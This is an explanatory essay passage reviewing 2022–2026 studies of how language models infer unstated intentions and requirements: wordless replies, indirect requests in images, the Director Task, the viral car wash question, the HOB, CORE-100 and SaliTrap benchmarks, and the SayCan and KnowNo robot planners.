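Other models err by being too logical. If someone says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten dollars", most people assume they won't be paid if they don't mow it, though that doesn't strictly follow. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on "if" sentences in four languages. Some models followed the logic perfectly but missed the inferences people add, while others stuck to a single interpretation throughout.

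Small changes to a test item can also show that a model's success was shallow. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered false-belief stories that a text-only GPT-3.5 model had answered correctly. In one, he made a mislabeled container transparent so the character could see what was inside, but the model still said she would believe the label. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, note that researchers responded to such results by building longer, more complicated tests, which made failures harder to explain.

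### Replies without words

*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) includes test items in which a reply conveys something without words. In one item, a person asks another for help moving house that weekend, and the reply is three dots, representing silence. The correct interpretation is that the second person is declining. In another, someone whose boss wants ten pages of a report every day points to a broken laptop. Other replies consist of an emoji that stands for a facial expression.

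The models received everything as text. The researchers compared the models' accuracy on these replies with their accuracy on indirect replies in words, such as "Oh, my legs hurt" in answer to a request for help with moving.

| | Trained on images? | Replies in words | Replies without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 94% | 76% |
| o3 | Yes | 96% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 96% | 70% |
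| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 82% | 46% |

The models in the table read a description of each gesture, so they didn't have to recognize it by sight. Training on images gave no obvious advantage, since the best model was text-only. Across all the models in the study, average accuracy was 67% for movements, 51% for facial expressions and 45% for silence, so the models did worst when the reply contained the fewest clues.

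But this isn't a clean comparison, because "My legs hurt" offers an excuse, whereas silence could mean several things. People also did somewhat worse on wordless replies. More than half of the models' errors were true but useless statements, such as that one person had asked a question and the other wasn't responding. The models may have misunderstood what sort of answer the researchers wanted, much as a child may misunderstand the question of where Sally "will" look. A few solved examples helped the larger models, especially o3, which fits that explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Llama-3.3-70B but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. All of these models are at least a generation old, so newer ones may well do better.

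### Requests with the setting in a picture

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents READI, a test with 45 items in English and 57 in Korean. Each item consists of a generated image of a situation, an indirect request and four possible interpretations. In one, a passenger in a car says "I think that spot over there is empty", and the right answer is that she is suggesting the driver park there.

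The requests have three levels of indirectness, such as "Can you open the window?" at the first, "I wish we had some fresh air" at the second and "The air feels stuffy" at the third. All the models accept images. On the English items, GPT-5.2 scored 82% overall but only 53% at the third level, while Gemini 3 scored 93% overall and 87% at the third level. The third-level scores are rough because each level has only about 15 English items.

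To check whether the pictures mattered, the researchers shuffled them so that each request came with another item's picture. Gemini 3's accuracy on the English items fell from 93% to 80%, and GPT-5.2's from 82% to 73%. Kim and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models were using the pictures. But guessing would get only 25%, so the models could evidently answer most of the items from the words and the answer options. In one item, for example, a speaker asks to borrow someone's notes from yesterday's class so that she can catch up, and the right answer is that she wants to borrow the notes. The shuffled scores also combine all three levels, so they don't show how much the pictures matter for the vaguest hints, where they should matter most.

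Most models did worse in Korean than in English. Kim and colleagues attribute many of the errors to gaps in knowledge of Korean food, social expectations and differences between generations, which is a lack of common sense about a particular society. HyperCLOVA, a model adapted to Korean, did slightly better in Korean. On the most indirect Korean requests, it scored 76%, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for Gemini 3.

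The researchers read the wrong answers and concluded that models usually recognized what was in a picture but didn't connect it to the request. They could have tested this by replacing each picture with a written description. If accuracy stayed the same, image recognition would not be the problem.

### What the other person can't see

If someone across a kitchen counter asks you for "the biggest pan", and a cupboard door hides the biggest one from them but not from you, they probably mean the biggest pan they can see. Psychologists test this kind of inference with the Director Task, in which a participant moves objects for a "director" who can't see all of them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to nine vision-language models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*.

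Each of the 12 pictures shows a small, a medium and a large block, and a partition that hides one of them from the director. If it hides the large block and the director says "move the largest block", the right choice is the medium one. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models chose the hidden block 78% of the time. Psychologists call this error egocentric because it treats one's own view as everyone's. The researchers also asked the models which blocks the director could see. In a separate prompt, they asked this before asking which block to move.

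| Correct answers out of 12 | What can the director see? | Which block should move? | Which block should move, after the question about what the director can see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
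| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash could nearly always say what the director saw, but it took the director's view into account only after a question drew attention to it. It failed to use what it knew, like the models that could rate how hot or heavy things are but rarely mentioned it. GPT-5.4 ignored the director's view even after the question. People make this error too. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, which used a different setup, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and children of about six did so 52% of the time.

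The researchers then removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the director could see every block. The largest block was now the right answer to "move the largest block", and each of the seven models tested this way got at least 11 out of 12. So the models could see the blocks and understood the instruction. The original and changed pictures make a good paired test, because only what the director can see changes. Six of the seven models mostly gave the same answer whether or not the director could see the largest block.

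Poor perception still explains some of the errors. Kimi K2.6 correctly identified what the director saw in only 5 of the 12 scenes, so it often lacked the fact it needed. The researchers didn't include Kimi in the tests without the partition. Poor perception can't be the main explanation for the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

### Reading intention from triangles

The same nine models did a second task based on short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips, one triangle seems to coax, mock or trick the other. In others, one just follows or chases the other, or both drift at random. Adults usually describe the triangles in the first kind of clip as if they had thoughts and plans.

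The nine models received each clip as 16 numbered frames in a single image, rather than as video, and described what was happening. Three language models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. On the clips of coaxing and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.3, compared with a published average of 4.3 for adults, and the highest-scoring model got 3.1. The nine models' average was only slightly lower, at 2.0, on clips in which the triangles were just following or chasing.

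It's hard to say whether the models failed to follow the movement or failed to attribute a purpose to it. When the researchers gave four of the models the frames in reverse order, the average score fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. A single frame produced a score of 1.96. The models apparently drew much of their answer from how the triangles looked in a still picture, and little from the order of events. People might also attribute less intention if they saw a grid of stills, but the human average comes from people who watched the moving clips and whose answers were scored by humans.

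Researchers could also tell the model in writing that the small triangle goes to the door, stops, turns back, and leaves only after the large one has nudged it twice. The model's earlier trouble would have been with following the movement if it then described coaxing, and with inferring intent if it still described only shapes and directions.

### Written scenes and seen ones

None of these studies gave models the same items in both writing and pictures, so the scores can't directly show how much harder it is to infer intent from a picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was tested in two of the studies, scored 97% on the indirect requests in Hu and colleagues' written items but got none of the 12 director's requests right. However, the two tasks differ in much more than the use of pictures. Gemini also got all 12 right after answering a question about the same picture, which suggests that it had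 been able to see what it needed.

Accuracy also dropped sharply for replies without words, where there was nothing to see. So perception can't fully explain the models' weaknesses, although it probably contributes to their trouble with the triangles and, for some models, with the director's view.

Yi and colleagues used written stories to separate the possible causes more carefully. One of their tests, MMToM-QA, describes what a person does around the house and asks what the person believes or is looking for. GPT-4o, which also trained on images, got 61% when it simply reasoned step by step. When it first turned the story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cabinet or picking something up, it got 77%. The researchers then added a conventional program that used the list to record where everything was and who had seen what. With that record, GPT-4o got 88%, compared with 82.5%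 for people. On questions about goals, its accuracy rose from 44% to 86%, while that of the text-only Kimi-K2 rose from 42% to 69%.

So even with the whole situation in writing, GPT-4o made most of its errors because it lost track of the scene, not because it couldn't reason about people. Access to the situation is of limited use to a model that doesn't keep track of the facts. But the remedy required the researchers to write the program's rules by hand, as Winograd did for SHRDLU.

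Some errors remained even with an accurate record. Yi and colleagues looked at 40 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on this test and a similar one, and judged that 27 were failures of reasoning. In one story, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, where she sees some chips and leaves them. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. It had the facts it needed to rule that out, since someone who wanted the chips would have taken them.

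## The car wash question: missing an unstated requirement

GPT-4o was given the decisive fact about the chips, but speakers often leave such facts out because they seem too obvious to mention. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

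Unlike the wife who hints about the garbage, this speaker states his goal, so the hearer only has to work out what the goal requires. The hearer can still misread him by treating the trip as the goal and advising him to go to the car wash without the car.

### Five models out of 53

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to 53 models ten times each. Wunderlich ran the test at Opper, a company that offers many models through one service. The models had to pick "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 33 never chose it, including GPT-5.2 and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. The other 15 chose it in some runs but not others.

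Most of the wrong answers included the same reasons, that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers included bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar Pro output "drive" in four of its ten runs, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving would.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question through an online polling service, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the models did better and 46 did worse. The people only had to press one of two buttons, so some may have answered without much thought. Still, having a body didn't guarantee that they chose the right answer.

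### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The speaker never says where the car is, and Grice's maxims provide an argument for walking, since a cooperative speaker who offers two options usually believes that either could work. A charitable hearer might therefore assume a situation in which walking would work, such as the car already being at the car wash or someone else bringing it.

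The models rarely gave this reason. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers relied on the short distance and about 20% on fuel or the environment. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but recommended walking anyway. Jo also told the model that the speaker was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. That removes most of the ambiguity, but the model chose "drive" in only 6 of 20 attempts, up from none.

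The wording does matter. In one of the polls in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, the choice was between walking to the car wash and "take my car", and all six models took the car. They included Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro, which had been unreliable on the original question. The new wording presents the car as something to bring along, whereas "drive" presents it only as a way to travel. (Sonar Pro's answer also mentioned the car wash test by name, so it may have had help.)

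### The frame problem

Online discussions of the question soon turned to the frame problem, as Jo notes. John McCarthy, who had wanted programs to reason from hand-written everyday facts, described this problem with Patrick Hayes in 1969. For a program that reasons in formal logic, someone has to state both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. When a person walks to a car wash, the person's location changes, but the car's location, the car's color and the price of a wash don't. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 separate statements.

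Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them. A broader version of the problem is harder to solve. A reasoner has to find the few unstated facts that matter to the decision without checking every unstated fact.

The car wash question involves both versions. Walking leaves the car at home, which is a fact about what an action doesn't change. The hearer has to notice that this fact matters and ignore irrelevant ones, such as the car's color. A language model relies on what it has learned from text about which considerations usually come up in a given kind of question, rather than searching a list of facts. When people discuss whether to walk or drive a short distance, they mostly talk about time, fuel and exercise.

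### How distance competes with the requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a short distance pulls a model toward the wrong answer. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could calculate the probability of each answer directly. Their score for a distance *d* is:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favors walking. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close.

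If the requirement that the car be there decides the answer, the car wash score should be below zero at every distance. If the requirement is only one consideration among others, the score should fall with distance just as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here δ is a negative number representing the effect of the requirement. All seven models fit the second pattern. The two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

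Qwen3-32B is a typical example. At 10 meters, its score was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The requirement lowered the score, but +4.9 still means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favor of walking. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash. Someone who understood the requirement would drive to the car wash at any distance.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favor driving to the car wash at every distance. But its average δ was −2.5, slightly weaker than Qwen3-32B's −2.9. It got the right answer because it only weakly favored walking to begin with, scoring +0.9 for coffee 10 meters away. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, it chose "drive" once in ten tries.

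The sweep measured only the models' first reactions, because Li and colleagues took the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could write out any reasoning. The effect of the requirement also varied in some models. For Qwen3-8B it was −8.8 at 10 meters but averaged −4.9. A requirement that only shifts the score can still be enough to produce the right choice. When the researchers varied the price of a cheap shop that didn't offer the needed service, five of six models avoided that shop at every price, although their scores still moved with the price.

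### Which requirements models miss

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a prominent detail such as a short distance or a low price suggests one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on these 142 prompts.

| Unstated requirement | Example | Accuracy |
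|---|---|---|
| Presence: something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place has to offer the service | Tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |

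Presence requirements were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 61% of these prompts right and Llama 4 Scout got 29%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91%. The misleading detail mattered here too. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the researchers weakened that detail, for example by moving the car wash farther away.

### Why a right answer can mislead

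Suppose a model has learned to say "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. It will answer correctly for car washes and tire shops without considering where the car needs to be. The problem shows only when the car doesn't need to be there. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, but this model will still say "drive".

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which consists of 100 paired tests. The two versions of each scenario differ by a few words at most. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The researchers counted how often a model made the cautious choice, meaning the option that satisfies the requirement, and defined selectivity as:

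S = P(cautious choice, requirement applies) − P(cautious choice, requirement removed)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "drive" or always answers "walk" scores 0. For Claude Opus 4.6, S is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. For the human raters, it is 0.96 − 0.10, or 0.87 using unrounded figures. The last column of the table shows how often each model made the cautious choice when the presence requirement applied, across the 16 scenarios that have one.

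| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity | Presence scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
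| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The first column gives ordinary accuracy, on which Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually made the cautious choice in both versions, so its right answers there are not evidence that it noticed the requirement. All ten models made unnecessary cautious choices more often than they missed a requirement, so accuracy on the first version alone overstated how well each of them did.

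Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to have the car washed means going home to get it. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that leans toward caution, but a high score for caution shouldn't count as evidence that the model understood what the speaker needed.

The comparison also favors people. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action. They calculated the human score from the same ratings, after removing the scenarios that confused people. HOB's car wash scenario was apparently rejected, since its identifier is on the list of candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. The exact reason isn't listed, but the rejection suggests that the famous question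 makes a poorer test item than many similar scenarios.

DeepSeek R1, a text-only model from early 2025, had higher selectivity than all the models in the table known to have trained on images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Its lead over those two is well within the margin of error, and both did better than R1 on the presence scenarios. Text-only Qwen3-32B likewise scored slightly above GPT-5.4. These scores show that a model can respond to unstated physical requirements about as selectively as people do without training on images. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out that training on images makes a difference.

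Models that grade such tests can over-apply a requirement too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers using notes that described the original requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on scenarios where the requirement had been removed. It made no mistakes when the notes contained only the question and the correct answer.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

One of the two options in the car wash question works, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests requests in which the whole plan is impossible. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items full of numbers that invite calculation. In one, a landscaper wants to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

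A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go on to plan or calculate as if the request made sense. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 8.8%. Models did worse on items that contained more numbers.

These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept an item only if a strong model had failed it. When a model solved a naturally worded item, another model rewrote the item to hide the problem better. The rankings are also hard to interpret because four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were the strong models used to select items.

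GLM-5.1 passed 27% of the items, but on another 44% it recognized the problem and carried out the request anyway. For such responses from four models, Wu and colleagues asked the model about the underlying fact on its own, without the sand, the budget or the schedule. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models have.

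The percentages make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is. The retest covered only cases in which the model had already shown some awareness of the problem, so we would expect it to have the knowledge. The researchers didn't retest the cases in which a model never noticed anything, which are the ones where it might lack the knowledge. The statements in the retest were also all meant to be true, so a model inclined to agree with whatever it read would have done well.

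### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, better instructions might help. Jo's first study compared several kinds of instruction, with 20 attempts each. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose "drive". Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Jo then added STAR, a template job candidates use to structure interview answers, which had the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. The model then chose "drive" in 17 of 20 attempts.

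Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. The model had described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. The template supplied no new facts, but it made the model write out the speaker's goal before recommending anything.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the template on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model answered correctly in 100 of 100 attempts. Jo also added the template to the prompt of a real job interview coaching product, alongside more than 60 lines of other instructions. There, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

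Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model answer before reasoning by telling it to "lead with specifics". In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and ended by recommending driving. But this can't fully explain the results, because with the profile that produced no correct answers, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after its answer. The longer prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and limited most answers to 60 words, and either could have affected the results. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to STAR.

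Wu and colleagues report that a short instruction to check first whether the task is physically possible raised GLM-5.1's score from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every item in the SaliTrap benchmark describes something impossible, so a model that responded to the instruction by objecting to everything would get full marks.

CORE-100 can detect unnecessary caution. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance would explain, and the gain was 0.04. For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions barely changed accuracy when the requirement applied but made unnecessary caution more common, so selectivity fell by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most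 prominent resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then made the cautious choice far more often when it was unnecessary, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a test without pairs would not have shown the drop.

The instruction to list conditions seemed to help on HOB. It raised the share of prompts answered correctly in all ten attempts from 66% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 51% to 58% for Llama 4 Scout. But on the prompts where a requirement applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, Llama 4 Scout's share fell from 67% to 57%.

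These results are compatible with Jo's. Three of the four models Li and colleagues chose already made the right choice more than 90% of the time when the requirement applied, so they had little room to improve, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0% on the car wash question. The fourth model, GPT-5.4, missed about half of the presence scenarios, and telling it to list the necessary conditions fixed almost none of those errors. This may be partly because CORE-100 asks for the answer on the first line. A model that answers before listing the conditions can't use the list to choose its answer, which is the problem Jo described. Nobody has yet tried STAR on a paired test, so it isn't clear whether it helps models notice the requirement or just makes them say "drive" more often.

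### Newer models and time to think

In May 2026, the blogger chorrocks tried a similar question on consumer chatbots with reasoning on and off, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. With reasoning off, four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving. Each result comes from a single attempt, and Wunderlich's ten-run test shows how unreliable single attempts can be. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, likewise said that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off.

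More reasoning didn't always help. In April, chorrocks saw DeepSeek R1 reach the right answer in its written reasoning, then treat the question as a riddle and recommend walking. In May, R1 still treated the question as a possible riddle but kept the right answer.

The newest models with published answers get the question right. GPT-5.5 still recommended walking in one Opper poll, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both recommended driving in another. Correct answers prove little now that the question is famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that it no longer works as a test because models have learned it. New paired scenarios would be more informative, but Li and colleagues collected their answers in July 2026, and there don't seem to be any selectivity scores for models released since.

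### Why models say "walk"

LeCun and others who think that language models lack a world model could point to the presence scenarios. A system that could predict the results of walking would predict that the car stays at home, and people rarely write down anything so obvious. But models do well on other unstated physical facts, such as that a sofa is too heavy to carry on foot. DeepSeek R1 also does better on the presence scenarios than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has trained on images, and that would be surprising if text couldn't teach such things. Models may still fail partly because they are bad at keeping track of where things are.

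The best evidence that models have the knowledge but don't apply it is that the same model can get the answer right without any new facts. Several GPT models did so with a reasoning mode switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so with the STAR template. After answering without a template, Sonnet 4.5 also nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the speaker walked, but this is weaker evidence because the question practically gives the answer away. Adding the fact that the car was in the driveway helped the model much less than the template did.

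A habit of responding to the most prominent detail fits with this explanation, because it accounts for what a model does when it fails to apply its knowledge. It explains why models say "walk" in particular, and why they say it less often as the distance grows. It can't explain the opposite error, choosing the cautious option when nothing requires it, which the models in CORE-100 often made. A model that followed only the short distance would tell someone buying a gift card to walk. These models seem to have a second habit of favoring caution, and which habit prevails varies with the model and the question.

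After a model recommends walking, a researcher could help separate these explanations by asking a neutral follow-up question about where the car will be when the speaker arrives at the car wash. If the model answered that the car would be there too, it would have lost track of the car's location or assumed that the car was there all along. An answer that the car would still be at home would mean that the model had the decisive fact and gave bad advice anyway.

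## SayCan: a language model choosing actions for a kitchen robot

A person told to walk to the car wash can see that the car is still in the driveway and ignore the advice. But when a robot carries out a plan it made with a language model, an overlooked fact about the room can ruin the task. SayCan, which researchers at Google and the robot company Everyday Robots built in 2022, was the first widely known attempt to give a language model facts about what a robot can do.

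*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduces SayCan with the example of a spilled drink. A person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the language model suggests using a vacuum cleaner. That doesn't help if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot can't use one.

The model correctly inferred that the person wanted the spill gone, but it had no information about what this robot could do in this kitchen. Ahn and colleagues, citing Bender and Koller, blamed a lack of grounding, because language models never observe what happens when somebody acts on their output. But a friend on the telephone who has mopped up spills all their life might also suggest a vacuum cleaner if they didn't know what the robot could do.

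### Useful times possible

SayCan starts from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Each skill is a short task that the robot has learned to carry out. The system then chooses one step at a time:

1. The language model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step. It gets the request and the steps so far, laid out as a conversation in which the robot lists what it would do, and the score is the probability it assigns to the skill's description coming next.
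2. A learned value function scores how likely each skill is to succeed, given what the robot's camera shows.
3. The system multiplies the two scores, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The system adds that skill to the conversation and starts again, until the winning option is "done".

In simplified notation:

P(skill advances the request) ∝ P(skill succeeds | current state) × P(skill is the right next step | request, steps so far)

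This assumes that a skill makes no progress if it fails. The value function comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward was 1 when a skill worked and 0 when it didn't, so a skill's expected reward is also its probability of success. Much of this learning took place in a simulator.

Suppose the list includes vacuuming but there is no vacuum cleaner in the room. The figures here are invented.

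| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to succeed here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The language model alone would choose the vacuum cleaner, and the value function alone would choose the apple. Together they choose the sponge, which is what the real robot fetched. (The real robot had no vacuuming skill, so the list had already ruled that option out. The value function matters for skills the robot has but can't use at the moment, such as picking up an apple when there isn't one in view.)

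### Planning and execution in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, both in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Human raters judged separately whether the robot had chosen a suitable sequence of skills and whether it had carried out the task.

| | Suitable plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
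| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| No affordance score, highest language score wins | 67% | – |
| No affordance score, model writes each step freely and the system finds the closest skill | 74% | – |

The paper's introduction says that grounding "nearly doubles" performance, but these planning rates show a smaller gain. SayCan produced 17 more suitable plans than the first version without the affordance score, cutting failures by about half. Five of the 17 came from a group of only 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. For example, the researchers gave the instruction "put the coke on the counter" at different stages of the task. SayCan planned 64% of this group correctly, compared with 18% without the affordance score.

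The language model mattered even more. When Ahn and colleagues fed the instructions directly to the robot's learned controller, it completed none of the 101. When they first matched each instruction to the most similar known command, it completed 9%. So a body and practice at the relevant skills were not enough for following these requests. Replacing the language model, PaLM, with an older one called FLAN lowered the planning rate from 84% to 70% with the same robot and skills.

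The language model sometimes inferred an unstated goal. When someone who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple rather than a soda and chips. But the language model also caused 65% of the errors, while the affordance score caused 35%. It had trouble with requests for a drink with caffeine or a snack that wasn't an apple, and on long tasks it sometimes stopped after bringing one of two things. The model therefore sometimes failed to understand the request, in addition to lacking facts about the kitchen.

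SayCan's formula also limits how the robot can use what it sees. The current state affects only the estimate of whether a skill will succeed. The language model's score depends on the request and the earlier steps, so the scene can rule out an action but can't change the system's estimate of what the person wants. If someone unwraps a loaf and says "pass me a knife", the robot can probably pick up the bread knife and the butter knife equally well. SayCan would then choose the same knife whether the loaf was whole or sliced.

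The affordance score doesn't have to come from the robot's own experience either. Ahn and colleagues also released a tabletop version of SayCan that replaced the value function with a program that detects objects in images. They didn't report success rates for this version, but it shows that the method needs some source of information about what is possible, and that the source can be quite simple.

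### Asking which bowl

SayCan picks one reading of a request even when several are plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask instead. In the paper's example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo keeps every option to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. The robot acts if only one option is left and asks the person to choose if there are more.

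The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. The researchers collect 400 practice scenarios with known answers and check the probability the model gave the right answer in each. If that probability was at least 0.2 in 85% of them, the threshold is about 0.2, with a small adjustment for the limited number of scenarios. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3 (also invented numbers), both are above the threshold, so the robot has to ask the user. In new scenarios like the practice ones, the right option will meet the threshold at least 85% of the time even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot will have to ask more often with a worse model.

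In tests in an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose a correct action in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. When it didn't ask for help, it chose correctly in 62% and completed the task in 51%. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials, which would be tiresome at home, although the researchers deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous. With a simpler method that chose correct actions equally often, it asked in 81%.

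Better common sense would make some of these questions unnecessary, since knowledge of what metal does in a microwave is enough to rule out the metal bowl. Other questions are unavoidable. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The prompt revealed only some of those preferences, and a body or camera would not have revealed the rest. The robot completed 74% of the trials with KnowNo, compared with 38% without asking.

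KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers accurately, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. If an object detector misses the plastic bowl, the instruction will appear unambiguous, and the robot may put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

### Seeing the objects

In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models miss objects. They used images from ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in simulated homes, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object and putting it somewhere. The table compares two commercial models with InternVL3-8B, a small model that the researchers trained further on examples from the same simulator.

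| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
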